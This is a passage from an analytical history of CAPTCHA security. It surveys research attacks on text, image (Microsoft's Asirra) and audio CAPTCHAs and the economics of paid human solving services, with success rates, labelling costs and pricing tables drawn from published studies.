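All of these attacks used some knowledge of the target scheme. In *The Matter of Captchas* (2024), Ousat, Schafir and colleagues asked whether one trained program could read schemes that were not in its training data. Most of the team worked at Florida International University, one member worked at Durham University, and another worked at Google.

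Most of the 14 publicly available solvers examined did well on the schemes they were trained on but often failed on unfamiliar ones, even simple ones. Some could output only a fixed number of characters, and others depended on a segmentation step that new designs disrupted.

The team had more success with an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object in an image, such as a car or a person, and labels it. Here the objects were characters. The detector can find any number of them and needs no separate segmentation step. Generated images were particularly useful for training it because the program that drew them also recorded each character's position.

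The detector solved 80% of challenges from 13 schemes it was not trained on. It was allowed more than one guess per challenge and averaged 2.1 guesses on eight of the schemes, so the 80% figure is closer to a success rate for a session than for a single attempt.

Ousat and colleagues also looked for text CAPTCHAs on the live web and found more than 3,000 websites with potentially solvable ones on login, contact or comment pages. The detector passed about 20% of the live challenges on a single attempt. More than 30% of the vulnerable CAPTCHAs were on sites in sectors such as government, finance and health. The team told the sites about the problem five months before submitting the paper.

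The 20% figure is the better guide to what an attacker could expect from an unmodified program. It is lower than many results in the earlier studies, but the program needed no new work for each site. At a 20% success rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 49% of the time.

### What a new scheme costs to break

The table shows what each solver needed for a new scheme. It leaves out the work of inventing the method.

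| Year | Solver | Labelled examples per scheme | Work and training per scheme | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Chellapilla and Simard | 1,600 challenges | A new segmentation routine | 4.9–66.2% |
| 2011 | Decaptcha | 100 challenges for a first result | A person chose and adjusted the methods | 0–93% (precision) |
| 2014 | Bursztein and colleagues | 26 per character | A round of human corrections | 5.3–55.2% |
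| 2016 | Gao and colleagues | 500 challenges | Measuring character widths | 5.0–77.2% |
| 2017 | Vicarious | 5 per character for reCAPTCHA | Not available | 57.1–66.6% |
| 2017 | Le and colleagues | None for training | A hand-written drawing program | 42% and 81% |
| 2018 | Ye and colleagues | 500 challenges | About 53 hours of training | 3–92% |
| 2024 | Ousat and colleagues | None from the schemes tested | None | About 20% on live sites, one attempt |

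The success rates do not form a single series, because the researchers attacked different tests, sometimes under the same name. Gao and colleagues report 77.2% for reCAPTCHA, but on the easier digit test that Google introduced in 2013. Their program succeeded only 7.8% of the time on an older version. Ye and colleagues list the 77.2% under the 2011 version in their comparison. Their own result for the 2011 version, 87.4%, is not directly comparable with attacks from that period either, because they relied on public collections and image generators for most schemes that were no longer in use.

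The numbers of examples also refer to different things. Five pictures of each letter take much less work to prepare than 500 complete challenges. Le and colleagues used no real challenges for training but labelled 1,000 for testing.

Wikipedia's test is slightly better for comparison because four of the teams attacked it, though its images may have changed between studies. Their success rates were 28% in 2014, 24% in 2016, 81% in 2017 and 78% in 2018. The earlier generic solvers reduced expert work but did not do much better on this test than Decaptcha, which had a precision of 25% in 2011. The large improvement came when researchers trained neural networks on imitation challenges.

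The main reduction was in the expert work that solvers needed for each new design. The number of labelled challenges they needed also fell, from 1,600 in 2004 to 500 in 2018. Computing time rose, however. Earlier solvers ran on an ordinary desktop, while later ones needed days of training on a server.

Ye and colleagues needed up to two hours to collect 500 challenges automatically and estimated that one person could label them in less than two hours. Training the generator took about two days and training the solver about five hours, on a server with four graphics processors (GPUs). The final adjustment took less than five minutes. At an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU per hour, 53 hours on four GPUs would cost about $210.

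Some simple schemes need only a standard OCR model that is already trained and very little preparation of the image, according to WithSecure's *CAPTCHA-22* (2019).

Computing has become cheaper and image models better since 2018, so that year's figures are probably upper limits on the cost today. An attacker may be able to break a new text scheme that resembles existing ones just by running an existing program. A scheme with a new look may take a few hours of labelling and, at the 2018 level of effort, a few hundred dollars of computing. A design that is hard to imitate, as Google's was in 2018, would take more work or leave the attacker with a low success rate. For most sites, though, changing the fonts or adding new clutter now gives at most a few days' protection against an attacker who is prepared to retrain.

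## Asirra's cats and dogs

Microsoft's 2005 experiments showed that programs could read single distorted characters at least as well as people, and some designers gave up on text. In March 2007 three Microsoft researchers, Jeremy Elson, John Douceur and Jon Howell, introduced Asirra, which showed visitors 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out all the cats.

The Spokesman-Review's *Find the Felines* traces the idea for Asirra to HotCaptcha, which asked visitors to pick the attractive people from a set of photographs. Douceur thought attractiveness depended too much on culture, whereas the question of whether a photograph shows a cat has one right answer.

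The photographs came from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for homeless animals. Petfinder had 2.2 million photographs when Asirra launched and more than three million when Elson and colleagues published their paper later that year. It added nearly 10,000 a day. Volunteers at animal shelters had already labelled each animal, so Microsoft did not have to pay anyone to prepare the answers. In return, Asirra showed an "adopt me" link under each picture.

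Asirra did not meet the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, because Petfinder's labels had to stay secret. The designers acknowledged this by calling such tests "Class II" CAPTCHAs, which rely on a secret database as well as secret random numbers. They accepted this weakness because they expected photographs to separate people from programs much better than distorted text did.

### Partial credit and the human success rate

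A visitor who misclassifies one of the 12 photographs fails the challenge, even though 11 correct answers are good evidence of a person. Asirra's designers remedy this with partial credit, which they describe in the Microsoft patent *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit*. A visitor who gets exactly 11 photographs right does not pass but receives credit towards the next challenge. If the visitor then gets at least 11 right, the visitor passes. Otherwise, the visitor loses the credit.

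In the designers' experiments, this reduced the share of people rejected after two challenges from 2.8% to 0.4%. It barely helps a program that guesses blindly, because such guesses rarely get even 11 photographs right. The program's chance of passing a challenge rises from 1 in 4,096 to 1 in 3,957. Accepting every answer with 11 correct would have raised it to 1 in 315.

These figures also help explain the 99.6% human success rate in the 2007 paper. It exactly matches a rejection rate of 0.4%, so it probably describes sessions of up to two challenges with partial credit. The success rate for a single challenge was lower. If 2.8% of people failed twice in a row and failures were independent, people failed about 17% of individual challenges and passed about 83%, which corresponds to 98.5% accuracy per photograph.

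### The token bucket and the 1 in 54,000 claim

The second safeguard, the token bucket, limits how much a visitor can gain by guessing repeatedly. In Douceur and colleagues' example, each network address starts with 100 tokens. Every answer uses one token, and every correct answer adds five. Once the tokens run out, the site treats the next correct answer as wrong but still adds the five tokens, so the visitor has to solve another challenge.

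Most people never run out of tokens unless they share an address with an attacker. A program that gets most challenges wrong soon runs out, and from then on it needs two correct answers close together to be accepted. If it solves a fraction p of challenges, and p is below one in five, the site accepts a fraction of about 5p² of its answers in the long run. For blind guessing, that is about one answer in 3.4 million.

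Elson and colleagues claimed that, barring a major advance in machine vision, computers would have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving Asirra. This figure makes sense only if it includes the effect of Asirra's safeguards, because blind guessing already solves 1 in 4,096 challenges, and a program with any ability to tell cats from dogs should do better.

According to *Machine learning attacks against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, the designers estimated that a machine vision attack would pass 0.2% of challenges. That is what a program would achieve if it named 60% of photographs correctly:

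- Without safeguards, it passes 0.6^12 of challenges, or 1 in 459.
- Partial credit raises this to 1 in 404.
- A token bucket that awards three tokens for each correct answer lowers it to 3 × (1/404)², or about 1 in 54,400.

The close match suggests that the designers reached their figure this way. However, the three tokens are an inference, since the patent application's example awards five.

The claim therefore depended on programs staying near 60% accuracy per photograph and on every website using the token bucket. Without the token bucket, a program had about a 1 in 400 chance of passing a challenge, even if the 60% estimate was right.

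### Golle's attack

The estimate of what machine vision could do proved wrong within a year. In March 2008 Philippe Golle, a researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center, posted a preprint describing a program that classified 82.7% of Asirra's photographs correctly. At that accuracy, the program would pass 10.3% of challenges.

Microsoft kept the labels secret, so Golle had to label his own examples. Yu and Yan, in *Security Design in Human Computation Games*, call this work tedious and expensive, and put the number of photographs at 13,000. But this is a modest amount of work for an attacker. People could solve a 12-photograph challenge in under 30 seconds. At 2.5 seconds per photograph, one person could label all 13,000 in about nine hours.

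Golle's program reduced each photograph to two lists of numbers, without looking for ears, noses or any other part of an animal. One list held 15,760 colour features, which recorded whether particular colours appeared in particular areas of the picture. The other held 5,000 texture features, which measured how closely some part of the picture resembled each of 5,000 small sample patches. Each feature alone is weak evidence of whether the animal is a cat, but thousands of them combined can be much stronger evidence.

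To combine the clues, Golle trained two support-vector machines, one on colour and one on texture. A support-vector machine treats each photograph as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and finds the boundary that separates the labelled cats from the labelled dogs with the widest possible margin. It classifies a new photograph as a cat or a dog according to which side of the boundary the photograph falls on. Golle's final program combined the outputs of both machines.

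The size of Petfinder's collection offered little protection against this method. Douceur had told The Spokesman-Review that if there were only 15 or so pictures, someone could spend a weekend putting them all in a database. Petfinder's three million photographs, with thousands added every day, prevented that. But Golle's program only had to learn what cats and dogs generally look like, and it did so from less than half a percent of the collection.

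The figures to cite for this attack are 82.7% per photograph and 10.3% per challenge. Both the March preprint and the October 2008 conference paper give them, for a combination of support-vector machines. Some sources give 80.6% and 7.5% instead, which appear in a version of the abstract on the website of the research institute SRI. That version describes one support-vector machine trained on colour and texture together, and its wording is closer to the preprint than to the final paper, so it is probably from an earlier draft, written before Golle improved the program.

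### The safeguards against a better program

Golle also examined both safeguards. He found that partial credit weakened Asirra considerably and recommended against it. The designers had tested the rule against blind guessing, but a fairly accurate program often misclassifies just one photograph, so the rule helps it as it helps people. At 82.7% accuracy, a program gets exactly 11 photographs right in about 26% of challenges, compared with 0.3% for blind guessing. By the formulas in Microsoft's patent, partial credit would raise the program's success rate from about 10% to 15%.

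He was more favourable about the token bucket, which he thought could keep Asirra usable. How much it helps depends on its settings. The long-run success rate of Golle's program falls from 10.3% to 5.3% if each correct answer earns five tokens, and to about 1.1% if each earns one. With a starting allowance of 100 tokens and five per correct answer, the program would pass about 21 times on average from each new network address before the tokens ran out. That allowance was harmless against blind guessing, but it would have let an attacker who ran the program from thousands of addresses pass many times.

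The token bucket also has no lasting effect on a program that passes more than one challenge in five. Such a program earns tokens, five at a time, faster than it spends them, so it never runs out. This limit became important as programs improved.

### Faces, and networks trained on other pictures

A program crossed that limit in 2012. *Cats and Dogs*, by Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, reported 92.9% accuracy on 24,990 photographs that Microsoft had released for research, and estimated a 42% chance of passing a challenge. Asirra was still protecting some websites at the time.

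Their program looked for faces, because a pet's body bends into too many shapes to model easily. It represented a face as one central part joined by imaginary springs to eight smaller parts. It searched each photograph for an arrangement of these parts that matched the edges in the image without stretching the springs too far. One model searched for cat faces and another for dog faces, and a support-vector machine used the best score from each to decide whether the photograph showed a cat or a dog.

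The team trained the program only on pet pictures that were not Asirra's, mostly from social websites and photo-sharing services. An attacker using this approach would not have needed to label any Asirra photographs.

In autumn 2013 Kaggle, a website that runs data science competitions, opened a contest called Dogs vs. Cats that used Asirra's photographs. According to the course notes *Image classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, competitors received 25,000 labelled pictures and had to classify another 12,500. BigDATAwire (2013) reported that first place would earn a $76 donation to an animal charity. It gave Golle's 82.7% accuracy as the state of the art, although Parkhi and colleagues had already passed it. It also said that 82.7% was enough to make Asirra obsolete, a stronger conclusion than Golle's own.

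Pierre Sermanet, a former doctoral student of the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun, won by classifying 98.9% of the photographs correctly, KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014) reported in February. He used OverFeat, a convolutional network he had developed during his doctorate. The second-place entry also appears to have used a ready-made network, from Berkeley.

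FastML's *Classifying images with a pre-trained deep network* explains that both networks had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. A competitor could remove the last layer, which names the object, and keep the numbers that the earlier layers produced. These numbers replaced Golle's colour and texture features, but the network had learned for itself what to measure. The competitor then only had to train a simple classifier to tell cats from dogs. FastML's *Yesterday a kaggler, today a Kaggle master* describes an entry that did this with both networks, let several classifiers vote, and came eighth out of 215.

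This approach soon took very little work. Microsoft's later blog post *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* reports 98.89% accuracy on the contest's labelled photographs. A pre-trained network took just under 23 minutes to process all 25,000, and the final classifier took 36 seconds to train. Microsoft tested the classifier on a quarter of those photographs instead of Kaggle's test set, so its claim to second place is approximate.

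### Steady progress and a sudden break

Because each challenge has 12 photographs, gradual gains in recognition look like a sudden break. The pass rates in the table are the accuracies on a single photograph raised to the twelfth power, which assumes that errors on different photographs are independent and that the site gives no partial credit. The human figures are the estimates derived above from the designers' experiments.

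| Year | Solver | Photographs correct | Challenges passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Blind guessing | 50% | 0.02% |
| 2007 | Designers' apparent estimate for programs | 60% | 0.2% |
| 2008 | Golle | 82.7% | 10% |
| 2012 | Parkhi and colleagues | 92.9% | 41% |
| 2014 | Sermanet | 98.9% | 88% |
| 2007 | People | 98.5% | 83% |

Golle's program was almost 33 percentage points more accurate per photograph than blind guessing, but its success rate per challenge was only 10 points higher. The next 16 points of accuracy added about 77 points to the success rate. Raising accuracy per photograph from 60% to 61% adds about 0.05 points to the success rate, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 10.

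The share of photographs that programs got wrong showed their progress more clearly than the share of challenges they passed, which would have suggested almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid collapse in Asirra's security. The error rate per photograph fell from 17.3% in 2008 to 7.1% in 2012 and 1.1% in 2014. The designers' estimate of a 0.2% chance of passing each challenge was particularly sensitive to small gains in accuracy, because a program that improved from 60% to 65% accuracy per photograph would pass more than twice as many challenges.

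The 88% is calculated from Sermanet's accuracy on individual photographs, which is what Kaggle scored. Sermanet did not attack the live service. The figure is probably a reasonable guide to how such an attack would have done, because the contest used the same kind of photographs and Asirra drew its photographs from a very large collection. A live attack would also have faced any limits on attempts.

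By 2014, showing more photographs would no longer have helped. With 24 photographs instead of 12, Golle's program would have passed about 1% of challenges and people about 70%, but Sermanet's program would have passed 77%. Sermanet's program appears to have been at least as accurate as the participants in the designers' experiments, though some of the participants' errors may have been careless clicks rather than failures to recognise an animal.

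Asirra therefore lasted about a year if a 1% or 5% success rate counts as a break, and nearly seven years if a program has to do as well as people. The date of its withdrawal is less certain. In September 2014 a message on a mailing list of the web standards organisation W3C still linked to Asirra and called it "an older project from Microsoft Research". The message's writer found the test intriguing but noted that it didn't work for blind people who use screen readers, which read web pages aloud.

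## Audio CAPTCHAs

A website can't describe a distorted word or a photograph to a screen reader without giving away the answer. Many sites therefore offer a spoken alternative, in which blind visitors listen to a recording and type the digits, letters or words they hear. Some organisations, including government agencies in many countries, must by law offer an alternative, according to Dark Reading's *Audio Captchas Easy To Defeat*.

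Around 2010, only about 1% of the CAPTCHAs that websites delivered were audio. But a site can't check whether a visitor is blind, so any visitor, including a program, can get the recording.

### Why the easier test sets the lifespan

If a site accepts an answer to either a text or an audio challenge, an attacker will choose the one a program passes more often, so the site is protected only until someone breaks the weaker test. Suppose a program passes 2% of the text challenges and 60% of the audio ones. By always choosing audio, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time, and even a perfect text test would not lower that rate.

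Programs passed Google's audio challenges far more often than its text challenges. In 2008 one program passed 67% of the audio challenges, while Yan and El Ahmad estimated that theirs could pass 8.7% of the text challenges. Ten years later, Ye and colleagues' program passed 3% of a newer version of the text challenges.

A site could allow fewer attempts at the audio test. That would mostly hurt blind visitors, who often need several attempts.

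### Spoken digits over noise

In a typical audio CAPTCHA, one or more speakers read digits or letters at irregular intervals over background noise. In *Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs*, Tam, Hyde and colleagues tested three of these in 2008. Google's played five to eight digits over voices speaking backwards. Digg's played three to six letters and digits over static or a sound like trickling water. An older version of reCAPTCHA's audio test had several speakers reading eight digits over backward voices.

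Their program finds the loudest moment in the recording, cuts out a short piece around it and classifies the piece as a particular digit or letter, or as noise. It then moves on to the next loudest moment. For each site, the team labelled 1,000 challenges, trained the program on 900 and tested it on the other 100. A support-vector machine, the method Golle used on Asirra, gave the best results.

The program got every character right in 71% of Digg's challenges, 67% of Google's and 45% of reCAPTCHA's. reCAPTCHA accepted answers with one mistake, which raised the program's success rate there to 58%. With 100 test challenges per site, each rate could be off by about ten percentage points, but all three are far above the team's 5% threshold. People passed reCAPTCHA's audio test only 70% of the time, so the program was close to matching them.

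Digg's noise didn't sound like a voice, so it rarely produced loud peaks that the program could mistake for speech. reCAPTCHA did better because its noise was also speech and its speakers varied. Von Ahn, who had helped launch reCAPTCHA, was one of the researchers. By the time they published, the service had added more distortion and extended the vocabulary to the numbers 0 to 99.

### A custom program against a standard recogniser

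Bursztein and Bethard's *Decaptcha* compared two ways of attacking eBay's audio test in 2009. Each challenge had six digits, usually from different recordings with different speakers and noise levels.

The first method used Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser. It returned an answer for only 3.6% of the challenges, and 28.9% of those answers were correct, for an overall success rate of 1.0%. A version tuned to digits did worse, at 0.3%, probably because the general version was trained on a wider range of background noise.

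The second was a program they wrote themselves. It looked for bursts of energy in the recording and learned the mix of frequencies in each digit. It answered only when it found exactly six bursts. Its coverage was 81.3% and its precision 92.3%, for a success rate of 75.1%.

They tested both on 10,000 recordings, but these contained only 50 different digit strings. eBay let visitors download the same challenge again with different voices and noise, so the researchers had collected 200 recordings of each string. A smaller test on 25 new challenges gave a similar result, 76%.

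Bursztein and Bethard estimated that an attacker with 10,000 network addresses, trying ten challenges a day from each, could create 1,000 fake accounts a day with Sphinx and 75,100 with their own program. Knowing how to build a recogniser therefore made a large difference in 2009.

### Noise that troubled people more than programs

The Stanford group then wrote a more general audio solver, also called Decaptcha, which worked differently from the text solver of that name. Bursztein, Beauxis and colleagues tested it on six sites in *The Failure of Noise-Based Non-Continuous Audio Captchas* (2011). "Non-continuous" means the speakers read separate characters rather than running speech.

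| Site | Content | Coverage | Precision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize | 5 letters or digits | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| eBay | 6 digits | 86% | 83% | 71% |
| Yahoo | 7 digits | 99% | 45% | 45% |
| Digg | 5 letters | 100% | 41% | 41% |
| Microsoft | 10 digits | 81% | 49% | 39% |
| reCAPTCHA | 8 digits | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The success rate on eBay's audio CAPTCHAs fell slightly, from 75% in the 2009 result to 71% with the new program. The paper reports an improvement from 75% to 82%, but it compares the old success rate with the new program's precision.

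To find out which noises worked, Bursztein and colleagues generated 4.2 million artificial challenges. Regular noises such as hisses and echoes gave little protection, and with most of them the program's precision stayed above 80% even when the noise was louder than the speech. Music and singing lowered precision more, because the program misclassified parts of them as digits, while people are good at following one voice among several. reCAPTCHA put about two false vocal sounds into each challenge, which helps explain its low figure of 1.5%. That figure is also uncertain, because it represents only three passes in the 200 challenges the team hand-labelled for testing.

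The false voices confused people too. The team counted a recording as labelled only if three paid workers gave the same answer, and only about 10% of the new recordings from Microsoft, Yahoo and reCAPTCHA met that standard. Even then, the team estimated that the workers had agreed on a wrong answer for almost a third of the Microsoft challenges. The team left out Google's own audio test because they could not get any reliable answers from people.

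### Stiltwalker and six weeks of changes

reCAPTCHA's audio test had changed again by 2012, when three members of the hacker group DC949 attacked it with a program called Stiltwalker. Each challenge now had six words. The background noise contained no high frequencies, so the words stood out in a chart of the sound's frequencies, according to *How a trio of hackers brought Google's reCAPTCHA to its knees* (2012). The service also had a limited stock of recordings, so Stiltwalker could recognise some that it had met before and use a neural network for the rest. DC949's *Stiltwalker* reports a success rate of 99.1%, without a sample size.

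The group released the program on 26 May 2012, but it no longer worked because Google had replaced the test. DC949's timeline puts the change two and a half hours before the release, while Hackaday's *stiltwalker beat audio recaptcha* (2012) puts it about an hour before the talk.

Google later switched to twelve digits in three tight groups of four. On 30 June DC949 released a version that located the groups, cut each into four equal parts and passed 61% of challenges. The next day Google went back to the harder word test it had introduced in May, and three days later DC949 passed 59% of that test's challenges. On 7 July Google changed the words, its fourth change to the test in six weeks.

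The word test that Google introduced in May was extremely hard for people. In *Revised audio captcha is too difficult for most users*, a June post on reCAPTCHA's support forum, Lynch (2012) reported that a blind tester had spent four hours on the audio test without passing. Another forum member, Anita Foley, reported that only one user had passed in 30 tests. These reports are informal and may cover more than one version, but DC949's program seems to have passed the same test far more often than Foley's participants did.

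The July change stopped Stiltwalker. DC949's members tried 30 of the new challenges by hand and failed all of them, so they had no correct answers to train the program on.

### Free speech recognition

Most earlier attacks had used a recogniser trained for each test. In July 2012 DC949 also attacked Slashdot's audio test with what appears to have been the speech recogniser from Google's Chrome browser, and passed 56% of challenges. Five years later, free online speech-to-text services were good enough to attack reCAPTCHA.

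*unCaptcha*, by Bock, Patel, Hughey and Levin at the University of Maryland, describes an attack on reCAPTCHA's audio challenge. In 2017 the most difficult version, given to visitors reCAPTCHA flagged as suspicious, was ten spoken digits. The program cut the recording at the silences and sent each digit to six speech recognition services. These services were built for ordinary speech and often returned words instead of digits, so the program used a list of sound-alikes to convert "free" to 3 and "mine" to 9. It then combined the services' answers for each digit, giving more weight to the more accurate services.

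The program passed 85.15% of 459 challenges from live websites in an average of 5.4 seconds, although the recordings lasted about 19 seconds. No service passed much more than 10% by itself.

The 85% figure is slightly inflated. The researchers noticed that the program often failed to recognise the digit 6, so they made it answer "6" whenever it recognised nothing. They measured the benefit on the same 459 challenges. Without this rule, the success rate was 80.3%.

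reCAPTCHA also helped the program by accepting nine correct digits out of ten. The program named 93.4% of digits correctly, so it would have passed only about 51% of challenges if all ten had to be right, assuming independent errors. Allowing one mistake raises that to about 86%.

Without the sound-alike list, Sphinx, one of the six services, identified only 7% of the digits correctly, while Google Cloud, the best, identified 56%. The improvement since 2009 came largely from better recognisers, which companies had built for other purposes and let anyone use.

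The table shows how much labelling each attack needed.

| Year | Solver | Recogniser | Labelling for each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Tam and colleagues | Custom | 900 challenges for training |
| 2009 | Bursztein and Bethard | Custom | 8 digit strings, with 1,000 recordings of each |
| 2011 | Bursztein and colleagues | Custom | 300 challenges for the hardest tests |
| 2012 | DC949 | Custom, for reCAPTCHA | Apparently tens of thousands of samples |
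| 2017 | Bock and colleagues | Six public services | Almost 100 challenges, for the sound-alikes |

The 2017 program ran on a free cloud server with one gigabyte of memory. The speech services it used were also free, though some had monthly limits. An attacker no longer had to train a recogniser or know how one worked.

Bock and colleagues found that speech companies could not have stopped an attacker for long by refusing to transcribe CAPTCHA recordings. They also wrote a simple program that compared each digit with labelled examples and used no outside service. With 250 examples, which one person could label in under an hour and a half, the program passed 51% of challenges.

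### From digits to phrases

After the researchers reported the attack, Google replaced the digits with short phrases, typically of three or four words, which made automated solving easier. The University of Maryland's *unCaptcha* project page announced in December 2018 that a second version passed about 90% of the new challenges. The Register (2019) reported that this version sent each recording to one free speech-recognition service in a single request and no longer had to cut it into pieces.

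Tam and colleagues had recommended phrases in 2008 because people can use the surrounding words to work out an unclear one. But speech recognisers had since gained the same ability, and Bock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that phrases would not work for long. An ordinary phrase is also closer than a string of unrelated digits to the speech these services are designed to transcribe.

The researchers said Google's reCAPTCHA team knew about the attack and didn't object to their publishing the code while it still worked. They didn't say why, but Google may have been relying on its risk scoring to stop such programs. Later changes stopped the published code. In January 2021 Nikolai Tschacher, a researcher in Germany, adapted it to work on the version then in use, according to Vumetric's *Old Attack Method Against Google's Audio-Based reCAPTCHA Resurrected* (2021).

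### How often blind people pass

Blind people's success rates were low even on tests that programs passed easily. *Blind and Human* (Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier research, which found that, on average, people passed audio CAPTCHAs 50% of the time and took 51 seconds, compared with 93% and 9.8 seconds for visual ones. A study of an eight-digit test found a success rate of 46% and an average time of almost 66 seconds.

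The comparison is worse for random digits. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Usable and Secure Audio reCAPTCHA* (2019) found that visually impaired people passed 26.7% of random-digit challenges, while speech recognition passed more than 90%. If two passes in a row had been required, about 7% of visually impaired visitors and more than 80% of programs would have got through.

Some of the difficulty comes from the interface rather than the noise in the recording. A screen reader speaks each character as the visitor types it, which can drown out the next one in the recording. Visitors who wait until the end to type have to remember the whole string. Bigham and Cavender (2009) designed a new interface for existing audio tests and raised blind participants' success by 59% without changing the recordings. If that increase is relative, it would raise a success rate of 43%, the top of the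 range they had found on existing tests, to about 68%.

Fanelle and colleagues tried changing the task as well. They tested four designs with 67 visually impaired people, 33 of whom completed all three sessions. One design left longer pauses between characters. In the others, listeners had to solve a sum, count how many times a character occurred, or count the sounds in a category such as birdsong. People were faster and more accurate on all four than on an ordinary audio CAPTCHA.

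The sums and the sound categories were also the hardest for speech and sound recognition software to solve, but short answers are easy to guess. If a visitor has to count the birds in a recording of five sounds, there are six possible answers, zero to five, so a random guess would succeed about 17% of the time, far above the 1% threshold.

### Audio tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent research reports that programs have very high success rates on audio CAPTCHAs that only require transcription. *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025) cites an evaluation in which the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recogniser, reached 97% accuracy on digit-based audio CAPTCHAs. Commercial speech services reached 99% at less than one cent per challenge. These figures are second-hand and not tied to a particular live service, so they are better evidence about the type of test than about any site's current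 protection.

Designers have therefore looked for sounds that people and programs interpret differently. *Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar, Prasad and colleagues, 2022) argues that speech-to-text software had made audio CAPTCHAs ineffective, but that sites could not abandon them because blind people need them. It proposes small changes to the recording that cause a speech recogniser to make mistakes while people still understand the words. The samples were also designed so that a speech service could identify them as CAPTCHAs, with about a 0.02% chance of missing one. An attacker with a private recogniser could avoid that check.

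Another approach is to ask questions about what the listener hears. The test in *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) plays several conversations at once and asks which statement about one of them is correct. The weakest of three audio models, GPT Audio Mini, answered 46% of the questions correctly in clear audio and 20% to 27% under the harder conditions. The drop suggests that overlapping sound still causes trouble for that model. But the other two did better, and a site has to withstand the best model an attacker can use. GPT Audio Mini also missed more than half of the questions in clear audio, so hearing was not its only difficulty.

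*When Being Wrong Is Right* (2026) calls the difference between people and programs "increasingly difficult to sustain" because newer audio models can both transcribe speech and reason about sounds. These models also threaten counting and category tests, which held up in 2020 against software that could only transcribe speech or label sounds.

*Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes sine-wave speech, which replaces a voice with a few whistling tones that people can still learn to understand. The evaluation covers off-the-shelf speech recognisers and audio models, but not models trained on sine-wave speech. The attacks of 2008 to 2012 succeeded by training on recordings from the target test, so how long this design would last depends largely on how well it resists models trained that way.

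## Paid human solvers and the price of a pass

Attackers who don't have a program that can solve a CAPTCHA can pay people to solve it, and by 2010 several businesses were selling answers for as little as $1 per 1,000.

Paid workers may explain some of the Gmail abuse of early 2008. The Register reported that Brad Taylor, a Google software engineer, thought low-paid workers were opening the bogus accounts. The rate of sign-ups varied with local time, with patterns at night and at the end of the working day.

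### How a solving service works

A solving service usually finds customers through one website and workers through another. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) traces a typical order. A program that opens Gmail accounts in bulk meets a CAPTCHA and sends the image to DeCaptcher (not Stanford's tool Decaptcha), which charges $2 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. DeCaptcher passes the image to its partner site, PixProfit, where a worker types the answer and earns $1 per 1,000. The answer returns by the same route, and the program submits it to Gmail.

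The service keeps the difference. The owner of one mid-priced service told the researchers that half of his revenue was profit and about 10% went on servers and bandwidth. The rest went to workers and partners, such as makers of spam software, who brought him most of his business. These are his own figures, though his service performed as he had described when the team tested it.

### Buying answers from eight services

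Between September 2009 and February 2010, Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from eight services. They collected about 7,500 challenges from each of 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. Every five minutes, they sent one challenge to every service at the same time, for a total of about 175,000 requests.

| Service | Price per 1,000 | Requests | Answered | Answers correct (median) | Median time, seconds |
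|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigate | $1.00 | 28,210 | 98% | 88% | 9.6 |
| CaptchaBot | $1.00 | 28,187 | 80% | 87% | 12.8 |
| DeCaptcher | $2.00 | 28,284 | 86% | 90% | 17.1 |
| CaptchaBypass | $5.00 | 17,739 | 89% | 87% | 15.9 |
| BeatCaptchas | $6.00 | 28,303 | 91% | 90% | 17.3 |
| BypassCaptcha | $6.50 | 28,117 | 99% | 80% | 14.1 |
| CaptchaGateway | $6.60 | 1,803 | 95% | 88% | 21.3 |
| ImageToText | $20.00 | 14,321 | 92% | 89% | 9.4 |

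A higher price did not buy much accuracy. BypassCaptcha was the least accurate service and charged more than six times as much as Antigate. BeatCaptchas returned the same error messages as DeCaptcher, so it may have been reselling DeCaptcher's answers at three times the price. Speed was a better reason to pay more. For a customer who needed answers within eight seconds, ImageToText was better value at $20 than DeCaptcher at $2. Antigate was also fast, but it often rejected the team's $1 bids, so they bid $2 and usually paid somewhat less.

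The accuracy figures are approximate because the team had no answer key and treated the services' most common answer as correct. When they checked 1,025 challenges by hand, this method failed on just over 8%, including 16 that they could not read themselves.

Accuracy also varied between tests. The median service got 95% of PayPal's challenges right, 86% of Google's and 72% of reCAPTCHA's. The last two were the schemes that Stanford's Decaptcha could not solve, but anyone could pay people to solve them.

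### Working for the services

The team also signed up as workers at PixProfit and at Kolotibablo, which supplied Antigate. Over 82 days they received about 54,000 challenges. To avoid solving any themselves, they paid the same service to have its other workers solve each one.

The challenges sent to Kolotibablo and PixProfit showed which CAPTCHAs customers were attacking. Microsoft's was the most common on both sites, making up 26% of the challenges at Kolotibablo and 43% at PixProfit. reCAPTCHA made up another 38% at PixProfit. Russian websites accounted for much of the rest at Kolotibablo.

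Kolotibablo published the earnings of its 100 best-paid workers. Their average monthly earnings were $106 on 1 December 2009 and fell to $47 after the site cut its bonuses. The team compared these amounts to the wages of low-income textile workers in Asia. Most solvers presumably earned less than these 100.

To find out where the workers lived, Motoyama and colleagues wrote challenges that asked for digits spelled out in 21 languages. Workers at most services did well in Chinese, and some did well in Russian, Hindi or Tamil. ImageToText's workers scored in almost every language and even solved two challenges in Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, so some had probably worked out the pattern. Other challenges asked for the current time. Of the 1,583 replies that gave a time, 78% matched China's time zone.

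Workers could also learn a new kind of CAPTCHA. Microsoft put Asirra, its test with cats and dogs, on its Club Bing site on 8 December 2009. By 17 January, less than six weeks later, DeCaptcher was offering to solve it for $4 per 1,000, double its normal price. Its workers passed 696 of the 1,494 challenges that the researchers submitted, or 47%, in a median time of 39 seconds. That pass rate was well below the one in Asirra's own user tests but more than four times that of Golle's program.

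### When a pass is worth its price

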